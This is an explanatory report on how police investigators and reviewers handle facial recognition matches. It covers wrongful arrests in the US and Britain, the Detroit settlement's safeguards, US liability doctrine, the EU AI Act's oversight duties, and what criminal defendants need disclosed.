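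Only ten of the 196 FBI staff who had used one of these services had completed the bureau's three-day training course. Officials had told colleagues that certain staff had to take the course, but in practice the bureau only recommended it. The FBI was therefore stricter with outside police who searched its database than with its own staff who searched a commercial one. The GAO recommended that the bureau put its training requirement into effect.

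Both departments have since written rules on what staff may do with a match. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security announced a directive that forbids its agencies from taking law enforcement action based on a match alone. The Justice Department adopted an interim policy that December, barring the use of a match as the sole proof of identity. These rules apply to the investigator as well as the person who ran the search. Like the British rule, they depend on training, because an agent has to know what counts as separate evidence. The GAO's figures describe use up to 2023, so they do not show how many federal staff are untrained today.

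### Why investigators go without training

Agencies can enforce training more easily for operators than for investigators because operators need a login. An agency can withhold the login until an operator passes the course, and withdraw it if she misses a refresher. An investigator can receive a name and a photograph from a colleague without a login, so nothing in the process stops her from acting on them without training.

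Training investigators also takes more time for each match they handle. Suppose a force has 200 investigators and its searches produce 20 leads a year, any of which might go to any investigator. A half-day course for all of them would take 100 working days, or five days for each lead, and at least 180 investigators would not use it that year. A 15-minute briefing for each investigator who receives a lead would take five hours in total. These numbers are invented, but a force with few leads should probably brief investigators when a lead arrives instead of relying on a course they took long before.

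Investigators usually have to request a search, so the force could also set conditions on those requests. The search unit could refuse requests from anyone who has not completed a short module on corroboration. It could send each result with a form for the investigator to list the evidence against the person that does not come from the match, and a supervisor could check the form before an arrest. In an emergency, the supervisor could allow an exception and record the reason. The supervisor would see from the form when an officer has no other evidence, but would miss the problem if the officer listed a colleague's opinion of the photographs, unless the supervisor knew why that doesn't count.

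Investigators need training even when the operator who compares the faces is well trained, though some agencies may assume otherwise. A good operator reduces the number of false matches that reach an investigator. But the false matches that remain have already convinced a trained person, so they will probably also convince an investigator who only looks at the photographs again. She has to look for other evidence, such as where the person was at the time of the crime, and an operator's course in comparing faces does not teach this.

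## How did human checks fail when innocent people were arrested?

Police in the United States and Britain have arrested innocent people after software proposed them as matches and at least one officer accepted the result. Often the police already had information that should have made them doubt the match. No trial has established the facts of the cases below. Two ended in settlements, and much of the detail comes from lawyers for the people arrested, whose claims need to be read alongside what the police say.

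### Robert Williams in Detroit

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Officers sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned Robert Williams's expired driving licence photograph as a possible match. This account of the investigation comes from *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that later represented Williams.

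Detroit police then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up, which mixes a suspect's photograph with those of people known to be innocent. They showed it to a contractor who handled theft prevention for the shop. The contractor had not been there that day and had only watched the same poor video, but picked Williams. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and, according to the ACLU, left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the facial recognition match and the line-up were. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

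The person who reviewed the search for the state police could have refused the image or rejected the match. The ACLU says Williams was plainly not the man in the video. But its summary doesn't include where he ranked among the candidates or why the reviewer chose him, so readers can't tell from it whether the reviewer deferred to the software or misjudged the faces.

The detective had a better chance to prevent the arrest, because it takes no skill with faces to see that someone who has only watched a video is not an eyewitness. A supervisor could also have stopped the warrant by asking what the contractor had seen. The ACLU says that Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when it ran the search and had not trained its officers in the technology's dangers.

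The police blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology, as Wray (2021) reports in *Detroit sued over facial recognition arrest error*. The city's attorney, Lawrence Garcia, acknowledged police misconduct but said new protocols would prevent similar events (Michigan Public, 2021).

### What Detroit agreed to change

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city also accepted stricter rules, without admitting liability. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it for four years.

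| Stage | What happened to Williams | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the case | Police searched for a shoplifter | Searches only for homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion |
| Preparing the image | Police used a blurry still | An examiner describes the image's quality and refuses unsuitable ones |
| Reviewing the result | The state police returned a possible match | A second examiner and a supervisor also approve the lead |
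| Choosing the witness | The witness had only watched the video | Only people who saw the offender in person may view a line-up |
| Building the line-up | Police built it around the software's result | A supervisor first confirms that other reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| Seeking a warrant | The detective allegedly left out weaknesses | The request includes a report on the search, and two commanding officers approve it in writing |

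Police also need independent, reliable evidence to make an arrest or request a warrant. A facial recognition lead and a line-up identification together are not enough. That rule alone should have prevented Williams's arrest, provided the commanding officers applied it.

The search report must include the number of other photographs of the same person in the database and the dates police took them. If the database holds five pictures of a man and only one reached the candidate list, the likeness may be a coincidence caused by the angle or lighting of that picture.

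The rules also bar police from running a line-up that includes the photograph the software found. The ACLU (2024) describes this as a ban on using "the same photograph", which seems to allow another picture of the same person. That person would still look like the offender, so the requirement for other evidence probably gives more protection than the ban does.

All officers now receive yearly training on the facial recognition and line-up policies. Detectives in precinct units that use the technology, and their supervisors, also learn how a search works, why a lead is not an identification, how poor images affect accuracy, and that studies have found more errors for people with darker skin. The department had a year to train those already in these roles. But the agreement does not require a test of whether they can recognise a doubtful match or tell independent evidence from evidence that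 only repeats the resemblance.

The department can still dismiss officers who break the facial recognition policy. It had 180 days to audit past cases in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead, and had to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

### Robert Dillon in Florida

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The account below comes mainly from the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), whose allegations have not been tested at trial.

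An officer photographed the restaurant's video on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then searched a database of more than 38 million images, apparently using those photographs. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not tell the investigator that the result was only a lead, that the image was poor, or how many other candidates the search had returned.

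The investigator in Jacksonville Beach had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had said the suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon, who was from Fort Myers, was unlikely to be one. Dillon told the investigator by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after, though he could have travelled another way.

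Ten weeks after the incident, an officer showed the manager six photographs, including Dillon's. She wrote that she was 100% sure he was the man, although she had been busy that night and had not seen the whole encounter. The complaint says police never showed the girl any photographs. It also says the investigator's warrant application omitted Dillon's denial, the camera results, the distance and the remark about a regular customer. Officers arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

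Jacksonville Beach police replied that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to proceed with a warrant. Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would probably throw out an officer whose only grounds for arrest were a facial recognition hit. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, blamed "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

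If the complaint is accurate, the investigator could have stopped the arrest by checking Dillon's account. The department had a written rule that results were only leads and that officers must make their own "identity determination". But the rule did not explain what counted as corroboration, so an officer could think a line-up was enough. Training could have corrected that belief, but it would not have been enough if, as the complaint alleges, the investigator deliberately withheld contrary evidence. A supervisor with access to the whole file could have compared it with the warrant application, but according to the complaint, none did.

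### How a line-up can repeat the software's error

A line-up is a fair test only if an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. Facial recognition software breaks this condition because it selects the suspect from millions of faces for his likeness to the offender. The fillers may resemble the suspect or fit the witness's description, but they were not selected this way. A witness who honestly tries to remember the offender may therefore pick the software's candidate. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, calls this "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

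An investigator should give less weight to a witness's identification when software supplied the suspect, because the software can find innocent lookalikes. As an invented example, suppose a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If other evidence gives a suspect a 20% chance of being guilty, an identification raises that chance to 60%. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike found by software 40% of the time, the identification raises the chance to only about 27%.

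Under Detroit's rules, the officer who shows the photographs must not know which person is the suspect and must show them one at a time. This limits hints from the officer and makes it harder for the witness to compare the pictures. But the suspect still resembles the offender. Police could make the suspect stand out less by using other lookalikes from the candidate list as fillers. The rules advise against this, because even a witness who knew the suspect might then be unable to tell the faces apart.

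### Jalil Richardson and a second Jacksonville line-up

In April 2025 a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met at a supermarket. Investigators searched with an image from the car park's cameras, and the software returned Jalil Richardson, who lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as a possible match. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that the buyer picked Richardson from a photo line-up, but that time cards later showed Richardson had been at work in North Carolina.

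Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office disputes that facial recognition decided the case. It told Action News Jax that the buyer's brother had also picked Richardson, and that both men had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. It also cited unspecified "other information" and noted that a judge had found probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. The State Attorney's Office said the 85% match and the two identifications were enough.

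These witnesses had a far better view of the offender than the contractor in Detroit, so a rule limiting line-ups to eyewitnesses would not have helped. A second line-up might not have added much either, because the same lookalike can fool both witnesses. The investigators could have prevented the arrest by checking where Richardson was on the day of the sale. They knew the camera image came from Jacksonville and should have found out where he lived and worked before seeking a warrant. Requiring them to look for an alibi, and a supervisor to check that they had, would have addressed the error more directly than training them to compare faces.

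The office's reply also suggests a need for training. The office called the similarity score "a probability rating" of how alike the patterns in two photographs are. An investigator could easily misread that as an 85% chance that Richardson was the offender.

Even a correct facial match can lead to the wrong arrest. Biometric Update describes another Jacksonville case, in which a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs he had copied from another man's Facebook page. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, and police arrested him. To prevent this mistake, an investigator needed to establish who controlled the account that sent the photographs, which better face comparison could not have shown.

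### Two British cases

In January 2026 Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Software had linked footage of the burglar to Choudhury's 2021 custody photograph, which police had kept after an arrest that led to no charge. Officers held him for almost ten hours, as Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

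Choudhury says the burglar looked about 18, had no beard and had a different nose, eyes and lips from his. He says he offered the arresting officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. He also says the officers who came to interview him knew he was not the suspect once they had looked at the pictures.

Thames Valley Police apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said the investigating officers had compared the images themselves. In a letter to him, the force conceded that bias in the software might have contributed to the arrest, but an officer saw no need to raise the case for the wider organisation to learn from.

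The investigators had the best chance to prevent the arrest. Choudhury's solicitor points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that they were using a photograph more than four years old and that their suspect lived far from the crime. Neither fact cleared him, but both were reasons to look for a recent photograph and check his movements before arresting him. Training in comparing faces might have helped, but a simpler safeguard would be to send the burglar's picture with the arrest request and have the arresting officers call the investigator if the person at the door looked clearly different.

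In a South Wales case, the operator's error was closer to disregarding the software than deferring to it. The man arrested was 32nd on a candidate list with a score of 37.3%, far below the 70% that counted as a reasonable match, according to *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by his barrister's chambers, One Pump Court. The operator still chose him as a possible match. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that South Wales Police later paid damages and apologised for unacceptable service.

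The operator knew the man's score and rank, so a threshold that removed him from the list could have prevented this error, though it would also have removed some true matches. Blind verification by a second reviewer might also have caught it. With either safeguard, the investigator would still have needed evidence beyond a likeness.

### What the count of wrongful arrests leaves out

By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after relying on incorrect facial recognition results. The count includes Williams, Dillon and Richardson. According to the Dillon complaint, a witness had picked the software's candidate from a photo line-up in more than half of the cases.

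Nobody knows how many arrests followed facial recognition searches across the country, so the 15 known cases don't give an error rate for those arrests. Dividing 15 by the number of searches wouldn't give the rate of false matches either, because many searches find nobody, and reviewers or investigators may reject a false match before it leads to an arrest. In all the known cases, the false match got past those checks, so these cases can't show how often the checks work.

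The count is also incomplete. A person has to learn that facial recognition played a part before reporting it, and Choudhury found out only after making a complaint. Cases may take years to become public, so the count may be missing recent arrests where nobody has discovered the error yet. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, on a Maryland warrant in June 2021, but her case was not publicly reported until April 2026. The count excludes Britain and people whom police questioned but did not arrest.

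In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning that a facial recognition result was not an identification, according to the ACLU of Maryland. Warnings alone are therefore not enough to stop investigators from treating a result as an identification.

### Why fewer searches do not prove better judgement

Detroit police now use facial recognition much less. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports the following figures:

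| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

We cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to training rather than to lawsuits, rules or reluctance to use the technology. Training may have taught detectives to request searches more carefully, but the settlement also barred police from seeking a warrant based only on a lead and a line-up, which could discourage officers from requesting searches. The decline had also begun before the settlement, and the department had until June 2025 to finish the new training for detectives.

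A count of searches also doesn't show how well investigators handled the results. Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest in 2023 followed one of that year's 100 searches. If one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, the nine searches in 2025 would have had about a 91% chance of causing none, even if nobody's judgement had improved. Only one of the nine produced a lead, so there was almost no evidence for judging the investigators.

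Running fewer searches can protect innocent people by producing fewer false matches, but it may also leave some offenders unidentified. To find out whether investigators' judgement has improved, Detroit would have to examine what they do with each lead, including the evidence they find against the suspect.

### The police case for facial recognition

Police argue that facial recognition finds suspects they might otherwise miss, and that wrongful arrests result from bad investigations. The cases above partly support the second claim, because ordinary checks could have cleared several of these suspects. But the software can make an ordinary investigation less reliable by supplying a close lookalike for the line-up. A careless investigator may therefore be more likely to arrest the wrong person after a facial recognition search than after a tip unrelated to appearance.

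Most of the figures police offer concern live cameras. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites Home Office figures linking live recognition in London to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. It also reports a trial in Western Australia that scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, of which eight (about 3.8%) were incorrect. Police there reported 79 arrests in the first three months.

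A senior British officer, Lindsey Chiswick, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods took 53.9% more officer hours than one using live facial recognition. But Wilding found that the calculation left out the cost of the technology and ignored the offences involved, so an arrest for shoplifting counted as much as one for kidnapping.

In the wrongful arrests above, police used the searches to identify an unknown offender, so the savings and error rates from live cameras do not show how useful or safe those searches are. The large number of searches British police run on the national database shows only how much they use it. To show the benefit, police would have to report how many searches led them to the right person and how many of those people they would not have found otherwise.

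## Who is legally accountable for a decision taken with algorithmic support?

A court cannot hold software responsible for an arrest, so someone harmed by a false match has to bring a claim against a person or an organisation. Each person or organisation involved is accountable for a different part of the decision.

| Possible bearer | What they answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Following the search procedure and describing the result honestly | Employer; a court, if she misled the investigator |
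| Investigator or arresting officer | Having lawful grounds for the arrest and telling the truth in a warrant application | Courts; police discipline and complaints bodies |
| Supervisor | Their own orders and oversight | Courts; police discipline and complaints bodies |
| Police force or city | In the US, its policies, customs and training; in England and Wales, also its officers' unlawful acts | Courts, regulators and inspectors |
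| Laboratory | Its methods, records and evidence | Courts and accreditation bodies; in England and Wales, also the Forensic Science Regulator |
| Supplier | Its contract and its claims about accuracy; in the EU, also the system's design | Customers and regulators |

A reviewer can usually argue that she only supplied a lead and that the investigator decided what to do with it. Her position is weaker if she overstated the result, as the sergeant in Robert Dillon's case allegedly did.

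### Probable cause and the warrant

To arrest someone, American police need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable officer to think it fairly likely that the person committed a crime. An arrest without it violates the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, and a federal statute, Section 1983, lets the arrested person sue the officer for damages.

A judge's warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it from liability. The protection fails if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge and an honest application would not have shown probable cause. Dillon's lawyers rely on this rule in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), arguing that no reasonable magistrate would have approved the warrant after seeing everything the application left out.

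A federal judge in Kentucky applied the rule to facial recognition in November 2026. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes the case. A man had used a fake driving licence to try to cash a suspicious cheque in the town of Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's cameras through facial recognition software, which linked it to a custody photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. In his application, Kilmer said that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Officers arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors later dropped the charges because Osorio had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

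ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had cited an earlier case in which officers did not have to verify information from an FBI file. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work is different from doing nothing to corroborate AI output.

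### Qualified immunity

Even an officer who made an unlawful arrest may not have to pay damages, because qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Claimants usually need an earlier case with similar facts, which is hard to find when the technology is new.

Kilmer argued that no court had ruled it unconstitutional to rely on facial recognition alone. Meredith, the judge, rejected this argument because earlier rulings had already barred arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and because the violation was so obvious that no similar case was necessary. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and requests a warrant for the one it picks out. He accepted that facial recognition is probably more reliable, but said that trusting it without question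 was not very different in principle.

At this stage of the case, the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, including that Kilmer exercised no independent judgement and that the two men looked plainly different. If the evidence shows otherwise, Kilmer could still receive immunity. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a district judge's decision does not bind them.

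Many cases will also be harder than Osorio's because police will have both a match and a witness. In a brief for Porcha Woodruff's suit over her arrest in Detroit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a facial recognition result is inherently suggestive. If courts accept that argument, a line-up built around the software's candidate will do little to establish probable cause. Otherwise, an officer could turn a weak lead into lawful grounds for arrest by showing a witness six photographs.

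### When a city must pay for poor training

In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city is liable for its officers' constitutional violations only if the claimant can trace the violation to the city's own policy or custom. Unlike an officer, a city cannot claim qualified immunity, so it may have to pay even when the officer does not.

*City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) established that a failure to train can count as such a policy. Police in Canton, Ohio, had arrested Geraldine Harris and did not call for medical help, although she kept slumping to the floor. Shift commanders decided whether prisoners needed care, but the city gave them no special training to do so. The Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its failure to train shows "deliberate indifference" to people's rights and the lack of training caused the violation.

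Deliberate indifference is much worse than carelessness. It means that the city's policymakers ignored a risk they knew about or that was obvious. The Court gave the example of a city that arms its officers and sends them to catch fleeing suspects without teaching them when they may shoot. Showing that one officer was poorly trained, or that a better course would have prevented the harm, is not enough.

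*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) made it harder to hold a city liable for failing to train its employees. Claimants must ordinarily show a pattern of similar violations, because policymakers learn from earlier violations that their training is inadequate. A single violation is enough only when the need for training was obvious from the start. A city that keeps no record of false facial recognition matches can therefore say that nothing alerted it to a problem.

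### Killinger's suit against Reno

In September 2023 the facial recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Security guards stopped Killinger and called the police. Killinger showed Officer Richard Jager several identity documents in his name, including a driving licence that met the federal Real ID standard. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes Jager's reply from body-camera footage: "No it says it's a 100% match."

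Jager doubted the licence because the height on it differed from Killinger's by a couple of inches. He also suspected, without evidence, that someone at the state's motor vehicle department had helped Killinger obtain it. He therefore explained away the best evidence against the match.

Jager did ask for advice. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Sergeant Carl DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that police could identify Killinger from his fingerprints. Officers need probable cause before an arrest and cannot use the arrest to look for it. A supervisor is not liable under Section 1983 for a subordinate's mistakes, but can be liable for giving an unlawful instruction. The reported claims, however, are against Jager and the city.

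In a deposition in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility. He testified that the match required corroboration and had none. He also said the department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses, and that he had made perhaps hundreds of such arrests. This Is Reno, a local news outlet, reports that he had received no training on arrests involving facial recognition and that he apologised to Killinger. The department held a training session on the subject in September 2025, after the suit began.

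Jager's testimony helps Killinger's case against both Jager and the city, because it is evidence of an unlawful arrest and of a custom that led to it. Jager has also said that he would decide differently now that he has been trained, which suggests that the missing training mattered. The city can respond that any officer should know how to treat a valid driving licence without a course on facial recognition.

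Deliberate indifference is the most contested part. Reno had no policy on the technology, and its former police chief, Kathryn Nance, said training officers on it was not essential, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. Her remark suggests a choice rather than an oversight. Killinger's lawyers also say casino records show that the practice they challenge has involved nearly 1,000 people a year.

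The city's filings describe the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers would ask Peppermill to help identify suspects. If officials believed this, they can argue that they had no warning of false matches. But the same statement shows that police used the software routinely, and so had good reason to find out how often it was wrong.

How often the software was wrong is in dispute. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director estimated that about 10% of alerts were false, while a former security officer swore that up to half were false and that staff joked about them. At either rate, the software is far less reliable than "100%" suggests. To show deliberate indifference, Killinger needs evidence that the city knew about these errors or that the risk was obvious. The casino guards' knowledge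 is not enough by itself.

The department's response after the arrest may also matter. A city prosecutor could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the case to Detective Monique Sheahan. She watched footage of the banned man and concluded that Killinger was somebody else. Court records show that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. The order cannot have caused the arrest, but Killinger's lawyers could use it to argue that the department preferred not to learn of its errors.

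A policing expert for Killinger argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man. A violation of state law would not settle the federal claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) that an arrest with probable cause can satisfy the Fourth Amendment even if state law forbids it.

In late March 2026, Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant, without deciding whether it was liable. By mid-October, his lawyers had asked her to rule on the city's liability without a jury trial, and she had allowed the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, to take part in the case. Killinger has already settled with the casino.

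### When the match comes from somebody else

Responsibility is hardest to trace when one organisation supplies the match and another acts on it. In 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed. Fargo police have no facial recognition software, and their detective had received the match from police in neighbouring West Fargo.

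Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* describes their defence. They emphasise that other agencies ran the searches, deny that the detective relied on the match alone, and say any fault lies with Lipps or parties outside the city's control. They admit that Fargo had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no training in it.

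The agency that ran the search can reply that it only passed on a lead. Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight* describes a policy template from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance that recommends warning receiving agencies that results are only leads. An agency that gives this warning has a good defence. The receiving agency may then argue that it was entitled to trust another police force, much as Kilmer tried to rely on the ruling about the FBI file. Courts will have to decide whether a match becomes more trustworthy when a police officer forwards it. It should not, unless that officer has found evidence other than the likeness.

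Another gap in accountability is that nobody can win damages from a state agency under Section 1983 (*Will v. Michigan Department of State Police*, 1989). The Michigan State Police ran the search that led Detroit officers to Robert Williams. Someone in his position could seek damages from the individual reviewer or the city, but not from the agency that chose the software and trained the reviewer.

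A written policy can strengthen a claim against an officer while weakening one against the city. Under Florence's policy, facial recognition could not establish probable cause without further investigation, which made it harder for Kilmer to claim that he did not know this. The same policy would help the city argue that it had given its officers the right instructions. Without a policy, an officer can say that he followed normal practice, but the city is more exposed. A claimant can still lose against both if the court finds that the law was too unclear to hold the officer liable and that the city had too little warning to be deliberately indifferent.

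### What suppliers answer for

A supplier can usually defend itself by pointing out that every search system produces some false matches. If it told the police that results were only leads, one wrong candidate does not prove that the software was defective. Someone suing over an arrest would have a better case if the supplier had hidden a known fault or exaggerated the software's accuracy. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product under the rules on defective goods. In Reno, the name of the casino's supplier is not public.

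Regulators can act on a company's misleading claims even if no one has been arrested. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company agreed to stop making unsupported claims, but such an order does not compensate people whom police arrested by mistake.

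The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for detention alone. An innocent person held overnight would therefore have to prove one of the listed harms or sue the police under national law.

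### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. It classes remote biometric identification, including police searches for an unknown face, as high-risk. A passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity is not in that category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, since even the volunteers Fysh and Bindemann had warned followed many wrong labels.

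Article 14 also bars deployers from acting on a biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, although separate checks are not always independent. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception could therefore apply to the searches most likely to end in an arrest.

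Under Article 26, a police force, as the deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When police search recorded images for a particular suspect, they need authorisation from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours. They don't need it to make an initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which is the usual purpose of searching with a still from a shop camera.

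Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the result of a search of recorded images. This rule has no law-enforcement exception. Its effect will depend on how courts interpret "solely". The rule will prevent very little if they decide that a quick glance from an operator is enough to make the decision partly human.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, the general knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, loosened that duty in 2026. It also postponed the stricter training requirement in Article 26, but did not remove it.

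| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; amended version from 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight and deployer duties for biometric identification (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

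Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, European police are accountable mainly under national law and the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, which already restrict fully automated decisions. National authorities will then enforce the new duties, but each country decides whether they can fine public bodies such as the police. The Act also gives an innocent person no separate right to damages. The European Commission had proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

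### Bridges and the law in Britain

The leading British case concerned a man whom the software had not misidentified. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to South Wales Police scanning faces with live cameras in Cardiff. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found three faults:

- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no adequate legal basis.
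- The force's assessment of the risks to personal data was inadequate.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and so had breached its equality duty.

The force had stressed that an officer checked every alert. The court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software, and observed that people make mistakes in identification too. The supplier's decision to keep details of the software confidential did not excuse the force either, because the equality duty belonged to the force and it could not delegate it. The judgment gives forces a reason to demand test results before they buy a system, and it casts doubt on any claim that human review alone is enough to deal with an algorithm's bias.

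Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. Someone who wants damages for a wrongful arrest has to bring a different claim, usually for false imprisonment. The police then have to prove that the arresting officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion and that the arrest was necessary. The chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful acts, so, unlike in the United States, the claimant does not have to prove a failure in the force's training.

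There can still be a gap in accountability when one police force makes an arrest for another. English courts judge suspicion by what the arresting officer knew, and that officer may rely on a briefing. Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury for an investigation by Thames Valley Police. In a case like his, the arrest could be lawful if the briefing sounded convincing, even if the investigators who wrote it had checked the match poorly.

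The Information Commissioner can order a force to change how it handles personal data, and can fine it. People can also claim compensation for breaches of data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as fully automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in it, so a force may have to show that its reviewers do more than approve the system's output.

Parliament has not passed a law specifically governing police facial recognition. The Home Office consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026, and HMICFRS has since asked it to consider legislation by June 2027.

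### What a defendant needs to see

A criminal defendant can challenge a match only after learning that police used one. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that a police report may attribute an identification to reviewing footage and "subsequent investigation", without mentioning the algorithm. Kilmer's phrase "investigative tools" likewise left the judge who issued the warrant unaware of the algorithm.

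The rule that a match is only a lead can make this worse. Prosecutors who never present the match at trial do not have to defend it there. The jury may hear only from a witness who picked the defendant out of a line-up, and never learn why police put him in it.

A useful record would contain at least the following.

| Record | What it allows the defence to ask |
|---|---|
| Original footage and every edited image | Did cropping or sharpening change the face? |
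| Every search, including those that found nobody | Did police keep trying until they got a result? |
| Software version, threshold and database | How many errors should police have expected? |
| Full candidate list, with ranks and scores | Did somebody else look as similar? |
| Reviewer's name, training, notes and first decision | Did she see the score or the case details first? |
| What the investigator knew before the arrest | Was there any evidence apart from the likeness? |

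American courts have disagreed about how much information from a facial recognition search a defendant may have. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence if it could affect the outcome. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld a drug conviction although the defendant had not received the other photographs from the police search. The court said he could not show that the people in them resembled him, and so could not show that the photographs would have helped, but he needed the photographs to make that comparison.

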